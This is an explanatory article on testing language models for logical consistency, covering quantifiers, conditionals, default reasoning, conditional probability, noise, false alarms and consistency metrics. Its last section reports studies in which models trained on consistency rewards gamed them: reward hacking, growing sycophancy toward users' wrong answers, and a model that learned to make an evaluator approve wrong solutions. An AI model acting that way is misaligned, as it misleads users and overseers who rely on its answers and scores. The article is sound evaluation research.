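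A statement about a plural with "the" is hard to judge when the group is mixed. If three of five bridges are open, "The bridges are open" is not quite true, and neither is "The bridges aren't open". In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 100 scenarios of this kind and let them answer "true", "false" or "neither". The models were almost always right about statements with "all". For the positive statement with "the", they chose "neither" only 40% of the time. Yi-1.5 called it true in 39% of the scenarios, as if "the" meant "some of the", while Qwen2.5 called it true in 3%.

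The difference between these readings matters because restricting "bridges" reverses order in "Are all the bridges open?" and preserves it in "Are some of the bridges open?" The models also accepted the statement more readily when the group had only one exception. Writing "all" or "at least one" removes the ambiguity.

### Conditionals and defaults

In textbook logic, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. Adding a condition B to the "if" part can only remove cases that might make it false, so "if A then C" entails "if A and B then C". Many everyday conditionals don't follow this rule. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) gives the example "If this match were struck, it would light". This may be true even though the match would not light if it were soaked overnight and then struck.

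Stalnaker explains that people imagine a situation in which the "if" part is true and everything else stays as close as possible to the way things are. If the match is dry, they imagine someone striking a dry match. Adding that the match spent the night in water makes them imagine a different situation, which the first sentence does not cover.

Adding further conditions can reverse the answer again. David Lewis gives an example in a 1973 essay in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*. If one person had shirked a duty, no harm would have followed. If a second person had shirked too, harm would have followed. But if a third person had also done far more than duty required, again no harm would have followed.

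Lewis lists strengthening the "if" part among the fallacies, but offers a valid substitute that needs one more premise:

- If A were true, C would be true.
- If A were true, B might be true.
- Therefore, if A and B were true, C would be true.

The "might" premise means that B holds in at least some of the closest situations where A holds. Those are the closest situations where A and B both hold, and C is true in them because it is true in all the closest A situations. A tester can use the premise as a guard by asking, "If someone struck this match, might it be wet?" For a match that is safely dry, the answer should be no, and the tester drops the pair.

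Philosophers still disagree about whether strengthening is valid. Schultheis's *Reasonable Inferences for Counterfactuals* describes a strict theory, on which a conditional covers every situation in some set and the inference is therefore valid, and argues that the theory has considerable appeal. Defenders of such theories can say that mentioning water changes the set. Haze's *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening* shows that strengthening is safe if the situations relevant to the second conditional are a subset of those relevant to the first. Whichever theory is right, a tester who asks the two questions in separate sessions cannot assume that this condition holds. It is safer to name the cases outright, as in "Does every dry match in this box light when someone strikes it?"

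Generalisations with exceptions cause a similar problem. *A Tutorial on Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, by Brewka, Dix and Konolige, uses the classic example of Tweety. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can sensibly conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. This reasoning is non-monotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

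Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) formalised such reasoning. A default rule has the form "If x is a bird, and it is consistent with everything known that x flies, conclude that x flies." The fact that penguins don't fly blocks the rule for Tweety, although Tweety is still a bird. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* also discusses another default, the closed-world assumption that whatever a database does not record is false. If a timetable shows no train from Linz to Ulm, a traveller may conclude that there isn't one, but a later edition may prove that wrong.

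A model can therefore correctly answer yes to "Do birds fly?" and no to "Do penguins fly?" The answers would contradict each other only if the first question meant "Does every bird fly?" The tester can avoid this ambiguity by writing "every", or by asking which birds can fly and then which penguins can.

In strict entailment, by contrast, extra premises never cancel a conclusion. For one of their relations, Cho and colleagues joined two premises that each implied the same conclusion and checked whether the model still accepted it. About 2% of 3,013 tests failed, compared with 18% across all the relations.

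### Conditional and joint probability

An extra condition in a forecasting question can be part of the event or part of the evidence. If it is part of the event, the answer is a joint probability, the chance that both things happen, and the conjunction rule applies. If it is part of the evidence, the answer is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that the other is true, which can be higher or lower than the chance without that evidence.

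Suppose a region has 100 old bridges, ten of which have flood damage. This year 20 of the 100 will close for repairs, including eight of the ten damaged ones. Let B mean that a bridge is old, C that it has flood damage and A that it will close. For a bridge chosen at random:

- P(A | B) = 20/100 = 0.20
- P(A | B and C) = 8/10 = 0.80
- P(A and C | B) = 8/100 = 0.08

Learning about the damage quadruples the chance of closure, but the chance that an old bridge both has damage and will close is lower than the chance that it will close. The two figures are related by

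P(A and C | B) = P(C | B) × P(A | B and C) = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

The conditional probability rises here because damage is more common among the bridges that will close (8 of 20) than among all the old bridges (10 of 100). Other evidence would lower it. If engineers recently rebuilt 25 of the old bridges and only one of those will close, a rebuilt bridge has a 0.04 chance of closing.

Questions about joint and conditional probability can be worded almost identically. "How likely is it that an old bridge has flood damage and will close?" is about the joint probability. "How likely is an old bridge with flood damage to close?" is about the conditional probability, as are most questions with "if" or "given that". A monotonicity test needs the joint form, with "and" between the two parts of the event.

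Conditional probabilities still allow a range check like the one for averages. The chance of closure for all old bridges must lie between the chance for the damaged ones and the chance for the rest. Here 0.20 lies between 0.80 and 12/90, or about 0.13. If a model gave 0.90 for all old bridges, 0.80 for the damaged ones and 0.10 for the rest, its answers would be inconsistent, even though the probability did not rise when the tester added the damage condition.

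Even a joint question can give the model new evidence. Suppose a model gives a minister a 5% chance of resigning this year. The tester then asks how likely the minister is to resign this year over the bribery charges that prosecutors filed in May. If the model had no information about the charges before this question, 30% might be a reasonable answer. Resigning over the charges entails resigning, but the model had different evidence for each forecast. Both questions should therefore start with the same background facts.

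### What a question leaves unsaid

People often mean more than their words strictly state, and a model trained on their writing may answer accordingly. "Some" often suggests "not all", which linguists call a scalar implicature. Suppose all five of a town's bridges carry trams, but only two do so at night. Asked whether some of the bridges carry trams, a model might answer, "No, all of them do." It could then answer yes when the tester adds "at night" to the question, which breaks the existence rule.

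This reading seems uncommon, but how often it occurs depends on the prompt. Nakshbandi and colleagues tested statements with "some" in cases where every member of the group had the property. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1 failed to call the statement true 15% of the time and a DeepSeek model 14%. Replacing "some" with "at least one, possibly all" makes the intended meaning clear.

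An added condition can also change which things the question seems to be about. Someone who asks how many bridges a town has probably doesn't want planks over drainage ditches included. If the tester asks how many bridges shorter than three metres it has, the planks count, and the answer may be larger than the answer to the original question.

In 2016, Pavlick and Callison-Burch found a similar effect in judgements they collected on 5,560 pairs of sentences. In one sentence, President Obama cited data as evidence that the economy was improving. Readers assumed this meant the national economy, so they did not treat "the local economy is improving" as a case of "the economy is improving". For about 5% of the pairs, people judged that the sentence with the adjective implied the one without it, but also that the sentence without it ruled out the one with it. If both judgements were strictly correct,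 the sentence with the adjective could never be true. A tester can avoid such shifts in meaning by stating in both questions which region and what kinds of things to include.

If a question asks only for examples, the tester can still check them one at a time. If a model names a bridge as an example of a railway bridge over the Danube, it should also answer yes when asked whether that bridge crosses the Danube.

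A request for the ten longest bridges has the same problem as LIMIT in SQL, but a containment rule holds in the other direction. If the tester narrows "in Europe" to "in Germany", any German bridge among Europe's ten longest must also be among Germany's ten longest, because narrowing the region cannot add longer bridges.

"Every" implies "some" only when the class has at least one member. If a town has no stone bridges, a logician would say that every stone bridge in the town is open, since none is closed, but most people would say that the question doesn't apply. A yes to "Is every stone bridge open?" therefore doesn't guarantee a yes to "Is at least one stone bridge open?" Restricting a class can also empty it, so a model may reasonably answer yes to "Is every bridge open?" but not to "Is every stone bridge open?" The tester should use a class known to have members, or first ask whether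 it has any.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

A model may answer only one question of a pair. Its developers may have trained it to refuse certain requests, and an extra condition can make a question seem more dangerous or less so. For example, a model might refuse to list toxic combinations of household chemicals but list the ones that are dangerous to cats.

If the program records a refusal as an empty list, the test always passes when the model refuses the narrower question. If the model refuses the broader question, every item in the narrower list counts as a violation. Neither result shows whether the model's factual answers agree.

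Clarifying questions have the same effect. If the prompt is to list the bridges of Frankfurt, a model may return a question about whether the user means Frankfurt am Main or Frankfurt an der Oder. Adding "over the Oder" identifies the city, so the model answers the narrower prompt directly. The tester can name the city in full and run the pair again.

Programs also have trouble recognising replies that give no answer. Cho and colleagues found that 31% of the false alarms in their question-answering tests came from pairs in which the model had said in different words that the answer was unknown. A tester should record refusals, clarifying questions and "I don't know" as separate outcomes, leave those pairs out of the violation rate, and report how many there were. Otherwise, a model that refuses most hard questions could appear very consistent. Refusing a harmless question may be a fault,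 but it does not contradict another answer.

### Safe templates or wider tests

A tester can avoid all these exceptions by using only templates whose direction is certain, such as counts of bridges by place and date. Nearly every violation then shows that an answer is wrong. But these templates cover a small part of what people ask, and a model may answer repetitive questions about bridges well but give contradictory answers about contracts or medicines.

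The alternative is to test many kinds of question and have people review the alarms. This covers more, but the review can take a long time. Cho and colleagues had 99,099 failed tests to choose from, which would take one person more than 3,300 hours to read at two minutes each. The share of false alarms is also hard to predict. It ranged from zero to 57% in the earlier studies of language software that Cho and colleagues list.

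Violations still need review after the tests are repeated. Cho and colleagues reran each failed test until they had ten results. Of the false alarms caused by a badly changed input, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. Rerunning a test does not correct a badly changed input, so keeping only the most persistent violations would favour these false alarms.

Safe templates are the better choice for publishing a violation rate or comparing models, because readers can tell what the number means. Wider tests are better for finding faults to fix, since a developer can ignore a false alarm after reading it. The two also work well together. A tester can start with templates, add one new kind of question at a time, and review a random sample of its alarms. With 200 alarms, the sample would give the share of real faults to within about seven percentage points. Each cause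 of false alarms that turns up can then become a rule for rewording or dropping pairs:

| Cause | Example | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective that does not pick out a subset | "senators" becomes "former senators" | Check the whole phrase, or restrict by place, date or size |
| Adjective that widens the noun | "solutions" becomes "possible solutions" | Reverse the prediction |
| "Exactly three" | five bridges, three of them stone | Ask for the number, or use "at least" |
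| "Most" | most bridges, most stone bridges | Ask for both numbers, or restrict what follows the noun |
| Average or percentage | average age of stone bridges | Check that the overall figure lies between those for the parts |
| Superlative | longest bridge, longest stone bridge | Compare the lengths, not the names |
| "Only" | only Anna crossed on Monday | Ask about Anna and everyone else separately |
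| Plural "the" | "Are the bridges open?" | Write "all" or "at least one" |
| Stronger "if" clause | striking a match after soaking it | Name the cases, or ask Lewis's "might" question |
| Generalisation with exceptions | birds fly, penguins don't | Write "every", or ask for a list |
| Conditional probability | closure given flood damage | Ask for the joint probability, or use the range check |
| New evidence in the question | resignation over bribery charges | Give the same background in both questions |
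| "Some" suggesting "not all" | some bridges carry trams | Write "at least one, possibly all" |
| Shift in what counts | bridges shorter than three metres | State what to include in both questions |
| Request for examples | examples of railway bridges | Ask for all, or check each example |
| "The ten longest" | Europe becomes Germany | Check that Europe's German entries are in Germany's list |
| Empty class | every stone bridge, where there are none | Confirm that the class has members |
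| Refusal or clarifying question | an answer to only one of the pair | Record it separately and report how often it happens |

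## Noise, false alarms and errors the tests cannot see

A language model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes break a monotonicity relation by chance. Suppose a tester asks how likely a bridge is to close for repairs this year, and how likely it is to close in March. On average the model gives the year a probability 0.05 higher than March, which is the right order, but each answer varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances of two independent answers add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

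√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071.

The answers come out in the wrong order when random variation reverses a gap of 0.05, which is 0.71 standard deviations. If the variation is normally distributed, this happens in about 24% of comparisons.

A user who received both answers would still have reason to complain. But a tester usually wants to know whether the model contradicts itself reliably, and a single comparison can't show that.

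### Deciding what counts as a violation

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and compare the averages. Averaging n answers to each question divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n. Sixteen answers to each question reduce it to 0.018 and cut the chance of a wrong order from 24% to 0.2%.

Averaging doesn't help when the model's two underlying averages are equal, as they may be if the restriction hardly matters. The narrower question then comes out ahead half the time, however many answers the tester collects. The tester can allow for this with a tolerance, and report a violation only if the narrower answer is higher by more than some amount t. To limit false reports to 5% when the averages are equal, the tolerance should be

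t = 1.645 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of a single answer. For s = 0.05 and n = 16, t is about 0.03. This table shows how often four rules report a violation:

| Rule | Broad average 0.05 higher | Averages equal | Narrow average 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer each, no tolerance | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 1 answer each, tolerance 0.10 | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| 16 answers each, no tolerance | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% |
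| 16 answers each, tolerance 0.03 | under 0.1% | 4% | 87% |

Only the last column contains reliable contradictions. A wide tolerance on single answers removes most false reports but also misses three-quarters of these contradictions.

A tester who doesn't know s can measure the noise by asking the broad question twice, in the same words and in separate sessions, and treating the second copy as the narrower question. Any violation is then due to chance. This baseline also works for other kinds of answer. A model that says yes to a question 90% of the time will answer no and then yes, breaking the existence rule, in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of pairs. If 15% of the items in a repeated list are missing from the first list, and a containment test finds 17% missing, narrowing the question probably caused few of the violations.

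The baseline is a demanding comparison because both answers to a repeated question have the same average. Most restricted questions have a noticeably smaller true answer than the original question, so a good model should break the relation less often than it "contradicts" itself on repeated questions. A violation rate below the baseline can therefore still include reliable contradictions.

Some variation is systematic. If a company updates its model after the tester has asked all the broad questions but before the narrow ones, averaging will not remove the resulting difference. Alternating broad and narrow questions protects against this.

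Allowing a third verdict can also help. Zheng and colleagues describe AgentAssay, a tool for testing AI agents, which returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". In the example with 16 answers each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.035. If the narrower average is 0.06 higher, the pair fails. If it is 0.02 higher, the result is inconclusive and the tester can collect more answers.

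With a 5% error rate, a test run of 1,000 pairs could produce up to 50 false reports. The tester can rerun the pairs that failed, but should judge them on the new answers alone, since the old ones were selected because they failed.

### Failure rates in 560,000 tests

Zheng and colleagues note that many studies run each test only once or a few times. The largest set of results comes from Cho and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2024, found 191 relations for 24 language tasks and implemented 36 of them. Some came from METAL, an earlier testing tool, and others were popular, suited several tasks or were specific to one. They also favoured relations that were easy to understand, to avoid programming mistakes. The failure rates therefore describe a convenient selection of relations, not a random sample.

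They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all far behind the models of late 2026. The failure rate averaged 18% and ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. It also varied by task, from 12% for answering questions about a passage to 32% for naming the relationship between two things in a text.

At least 26 of the 36 relations are equalities. Only three predict a direction, and all three concern how strongly positive or negative a sentence is. These are the failure rates for some of the relations:

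| Change to the input | Expected output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | the same | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | the same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | the same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | the same | 17% |
| Synonyms | the same | 19% |
| Full stop becomes exclamation mark | stronger | 13% |
| Emphasising adverbs added | stronger | 14% |
| Nouns and adjectives in capitals | stronger | 21% |
| Keywords removed | different | 39% |
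| Two things in a one-way relationship swapped | the opposite | 80% |

In the first row, the baseline, sending exactly the same input twice produced a violation 10% of the time. Changing the capitalisation did not increase that rate, but paraphrasing raised it by about seven percentage points. The mix of tasks differed a little between relations, so these comparisons are rough, but noise seems to explain a good part of the 18%.

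Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because 62% of the failed tests failed in at least six of ten runs. But they reran only tests that had already failed once. A test that fails one time in ten had only a 10% chance of entering that group, so many more such tests must be among those that passed.

The three directional relations failed less often than the 25% average for their task. This fits the idea that an inequality can still hold despite small variations, though the average also includes relations that are harder to satisfy. None of the three is based on entailment. For example, an exclamation mark usually makes praise sound stronger, but "It was fine!" can also be sarcastic.

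The tool that ran these tests, described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), counts two numbers as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other. For free text it uses a similarity score, treating two replies as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. The researchers chose these thresholds by reading early results, and accepted missing a quarter of the genuine violations to reduce false alarms.

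Even so, the share of false alarms in their manual check ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Free text was often hard to compare. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next. Replies like these caused 24% of the false alarms in that task.

### How common directional relations are

Only about eight of the 191 relations in the catalogue predict a direction. The one closest to entailment replaces a term in a text with a broader one, and requires the relationship the model outputs to stay the same or become broader. Cho and colleagues did not implement it. Equalities are the most common kind of relation, followed by those that require only that the output change.

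Zheng and colleagues' survey covers 93 studies, of which 70 test language models. It doesn't count relations by type, but most of the tests it describes change the input without changing its meaning and expect the same answer. One exception is CheckList, a 2020 method that includes "directional expectation" tests. Another is MRSQLGen, which checks SQL queries written by a language model. It rewords the user's request, has the model write a second query, and checks whether the two results are equal or one contains the other. Pinolo does something similar, but looks for faults in the database system rather than in a model's query.

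Most of what researchers know about false alarms and noise in language-model tests therefore comes from equality relations. Monotonicity tests are probably less affected by small variations in wording, but they can also raise false alarms when the tester predicts the wrong direction.

### Cost, duplicates and finding the wrong answer

LLMORPH makes two or three model calls for each source input. Two produce the answers, and a third is sometimes needed to write the follow-up. Repeating the questions quickly increases the number of calls, and collecting 16 answers to each question in 1,000 pairs takes 32,000.

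Asking each question once and repeating only the suspicious pairs takes fewer calls. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs look wrong, the total is 2,000 + 200 × 32 = 8,400 calls. However, in the earlier example, 24% of the reliable contradictions would pass the single comparison and never be retested.

Testers can also save calls by comparing several narrow questions with the same broad one, so that ten pairs need 11 answers instead of 20. But one mistake in the broad answer can then cause many violations. If a model leaves Paraguay out of its list of South American countries, the test may fail for landlocked countries and for those that border Brazil or Argentina. Grouping the violations by missing item shows that they have a single cause. Database testers face the same problem on a larger scale. In MySQL, CERT produced 30,000 violations an hour that stemmed from three issues.

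Duplicates make a violation rate less certain than the number of tests suggests. If each broad question has m narrow ones, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 tests give as much information as about 180 independent ones. A tester who can run a fixed number of tests will estimate the rate more reliably with many broad questions and a few restrictions on each.

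To repair a fault, a developer also needs to know which answer was wrong. In an example from LLMORPH, GPT-4o received a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and a question about which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the tool added spaces. The relation shows only that the answers differ. A person reading the sentence can tell that "unknown" was right, because the sentence describes where glaciers form, not what they create.

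A third question can sometimes show which of two conflicting answers is probably wrong. For example, a tester could ask the model that counted 6 old bridges on the whole Danube and 9 in Budapest how many there are on the Danube in Hungary. If the answer is 11, the 6 conflicts with both of the other counts, while the 9 and the 11 are compatible, so the 6 is the most likely to be wrong. This isn't proof, because the other two counts may share a mistake. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to decide which inputs people should label by hand, which limits this expensive work to questions where a problem has already appeared.

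### Wrong answers that pass

Some wrong answers always satisfy a monotonicity relation. The simplest case is a model that gives every event the same probability. Several obvious companion tests also miss this error. If that probability is 50%, an event and its opposite add up to 100%, as they should. The model also satisfies the lower limit on a conjunction, F(P and Q) ≥ F(P) + F(Q) − 1, because for a constant c the limit becomes c ≥ 2c − 1, which is true for every probability.

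Dividing the possibilities into three parts exposes a model that always answers 50%. For example, a bridge may close this year for no days, for 1 to 30 days or for longer. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, but this model's add up to 150%. The only constant answer that passes this test is one-third, which fails the test with an event and its opposite, so no constant answer passes both.

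Other kinds of answer need different companions:

| Wrong answers that pass | Companion test |
|---|---|
| The same count for everything | The counts for stone bridges and for all others must add up to the total |
| Zero for everything | If the model agrees that the Chain Bridge crosses the Danube, its count of Danube bridges must be at least 1 |
| "Yes" to everything | Ask the opposite question, which should get a "no" |
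| An empty narrow list | Ask whether each item in the broad list meets the narrower condition, and require every "yes" in the narrow list |
| A broad list padded with false items | Compare it with a list that should not overlap, such as the countries of another continent |

The test for an empty narrow list sets a lower bound by requiring the narrow list to include every item from the broad list that qualifies according to the model's own answers. For example, a model's answers conflict if it lists no landlocked countries in South America, but lists Bolivia as a South American country and answers that Bolivia has no coast. The drawback is that the test requires one extra question per item.

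Errors that affect all the answers in the same way are harder to find. For example, a model might answer every question as if Ecuador had no coast. It would list Ecuador among the landlocked countries, omit it from the coastal ones and answer no when asked whether it has a beach. These answers would all be correct if Ecuador were landlocked. Entailment holds in every possible situation, including that one, so the answers cannot break any relation that rests on logic alone, however many such relations are tested. To find the error, the tester needs information from outside the model, such as a map.

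A second model may help detect errors that the first makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model got wrong in the same way every time, both in its most likely answer and in 15 random samples. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Comparing the two models' answers would thus expose many of the mistakes, but would not show which model was right. Other models may share more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) cite several studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes.

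### Consistency and correctness

If consistent answers are more likely to be correct, a tester can learn something from a pass as well as from a violation. The evidence outside forecasting is mixed, partly because researchers have measured consistency in different ways.

The most favourable results come from comparing repeated answers to the same question. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) generated 30 answers to each question in eight datasets, covering question answering, summaries and SQL. In all eight, correct answers resembled the other answers more closely than wrong ones did. They then used an answer's average similarity to the others as a measure of confidence. On the three datasets where they tested this, their best method scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 76–85% of the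 time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were older, such as Granite 13B and Code Llama 34B, and the pattern was weaker in a model given extra training for SQL.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this signal may become less useful as models improve. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of errors they repeated every time stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector based on variation ranked the varying errors above correct answers 82–92% of the time, and the repeated errors only 36–54% of the time. The lower range is nearly inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for showing no variation.

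A monotonicity test might still catch some of these repeated errors. For example, a model could leave Paraguay out every time it lists the countries of South America, yet include it whenever it is asked for only the landlocked ones. Comparing the two lists would reveal the omission, even though repeating the first question never would.

Cho and colleagues had reference answers for their source inputs, so their results show how much a violation reveals about the original answer. In 27% of all tests the source answer was wrong and the relation held, while in 10% the source answer was wrong and the relation broke. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. Dividing their figures for each task gives the share of source answers that were wrong:

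| Task | When the relation held | When it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| How positive a sentence is | 18% | 19% |
| Relationship between two things | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, the source answer was about as likely to be wrong when there was a violation as when there was none. The violations can still be useful, because the fault may be in the follow-up answer. Many of the changes, such as spelling mistakes, make the input harder to understand. The reference answers are also imperfect. The rates in the last row are so high partly because the comparison accepted only one of several correct relationships. A monotonicity test may do better, since restricting a question doesn't damage its text, but these results give no reason to treat a pass as evidence that the original answer is right.

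More consistent models can even make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten leading models produce something with a stated property and later judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. They compared the models' consistency on medical concepts with how often the models repeated mistakes from a catalogue that doctors had checked. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. A rise of 0.1 in the consistency score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. With only ten models, this estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

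The association also disappeared within individual models, which did not make noticeably more mistakes on the concepts they handled most consistently. It weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their 12 tests, in which a model scores as consistent if it writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. Many of the catalogued mistakes were also omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so the association may partly reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers.

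These findings are compatible because Xiao and colleagues compared answers from the same model, while Mancoridis and Hitzig compared different models. Repetition can help to identify doubtful answers, but the most self-consistent model might not be the most accurate. In forecasting, however, more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer might train a model to satisfy the relation, since the training would need no reference answers. But if the penalty applies only when the narrower event gets a higher probability, the model could avoid it by learning to give every event the same probability.

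Other consistency rewards have had similar results. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for agreeing with its own samples on 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. The questions shared trained parameters, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for part of this. If a model samples several answers to a question and is rewarded for each one that matches the most common answer, training pushes the probability of its most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. A model that starts with a 60% chance of a wrong answer and a 40% chance of the right one becomes completely consistent, while its accuracy falls from 40% to zero. When the right answer is already the most likely, the same training improves accuracy.

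This may explain why such training can begin well. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), rewarding self-consistency at first produced gains comparable to those from training on correct answers. Later, the models learned to give more consistent but less correct answers.

Consistency training can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored. But they tended to increase sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

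Africa and Mani study methods that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to show it, and that the effect grows with the number of replies. The fault becomes rarer if higher-scoring replies are less likely to show it. A developer can check which case applies on a small labelled sample before training. This check doesn't predict every effect of training, because in their experiments, training on the model's own replies without any selection explained much of the reduction in reward hacking.

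None of these studies trained a language model on a monotonicity relation alone. The closest case is MonoM, which trained a row estimator using both the relation and a reward for accuracy, and removed only about a fifth of the violations. Including some correct answers in the training seems wise for language models too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model received rewards based on an evaluator's opinion of its solutions. Its accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Including the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

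Training on a relation also makes it less useful as a test, since the model may have learned to pass the test without becoming more accurate. A developer who trains on restricted questions should keep other relations, such as partitions, and some questions with reference answers for testing.
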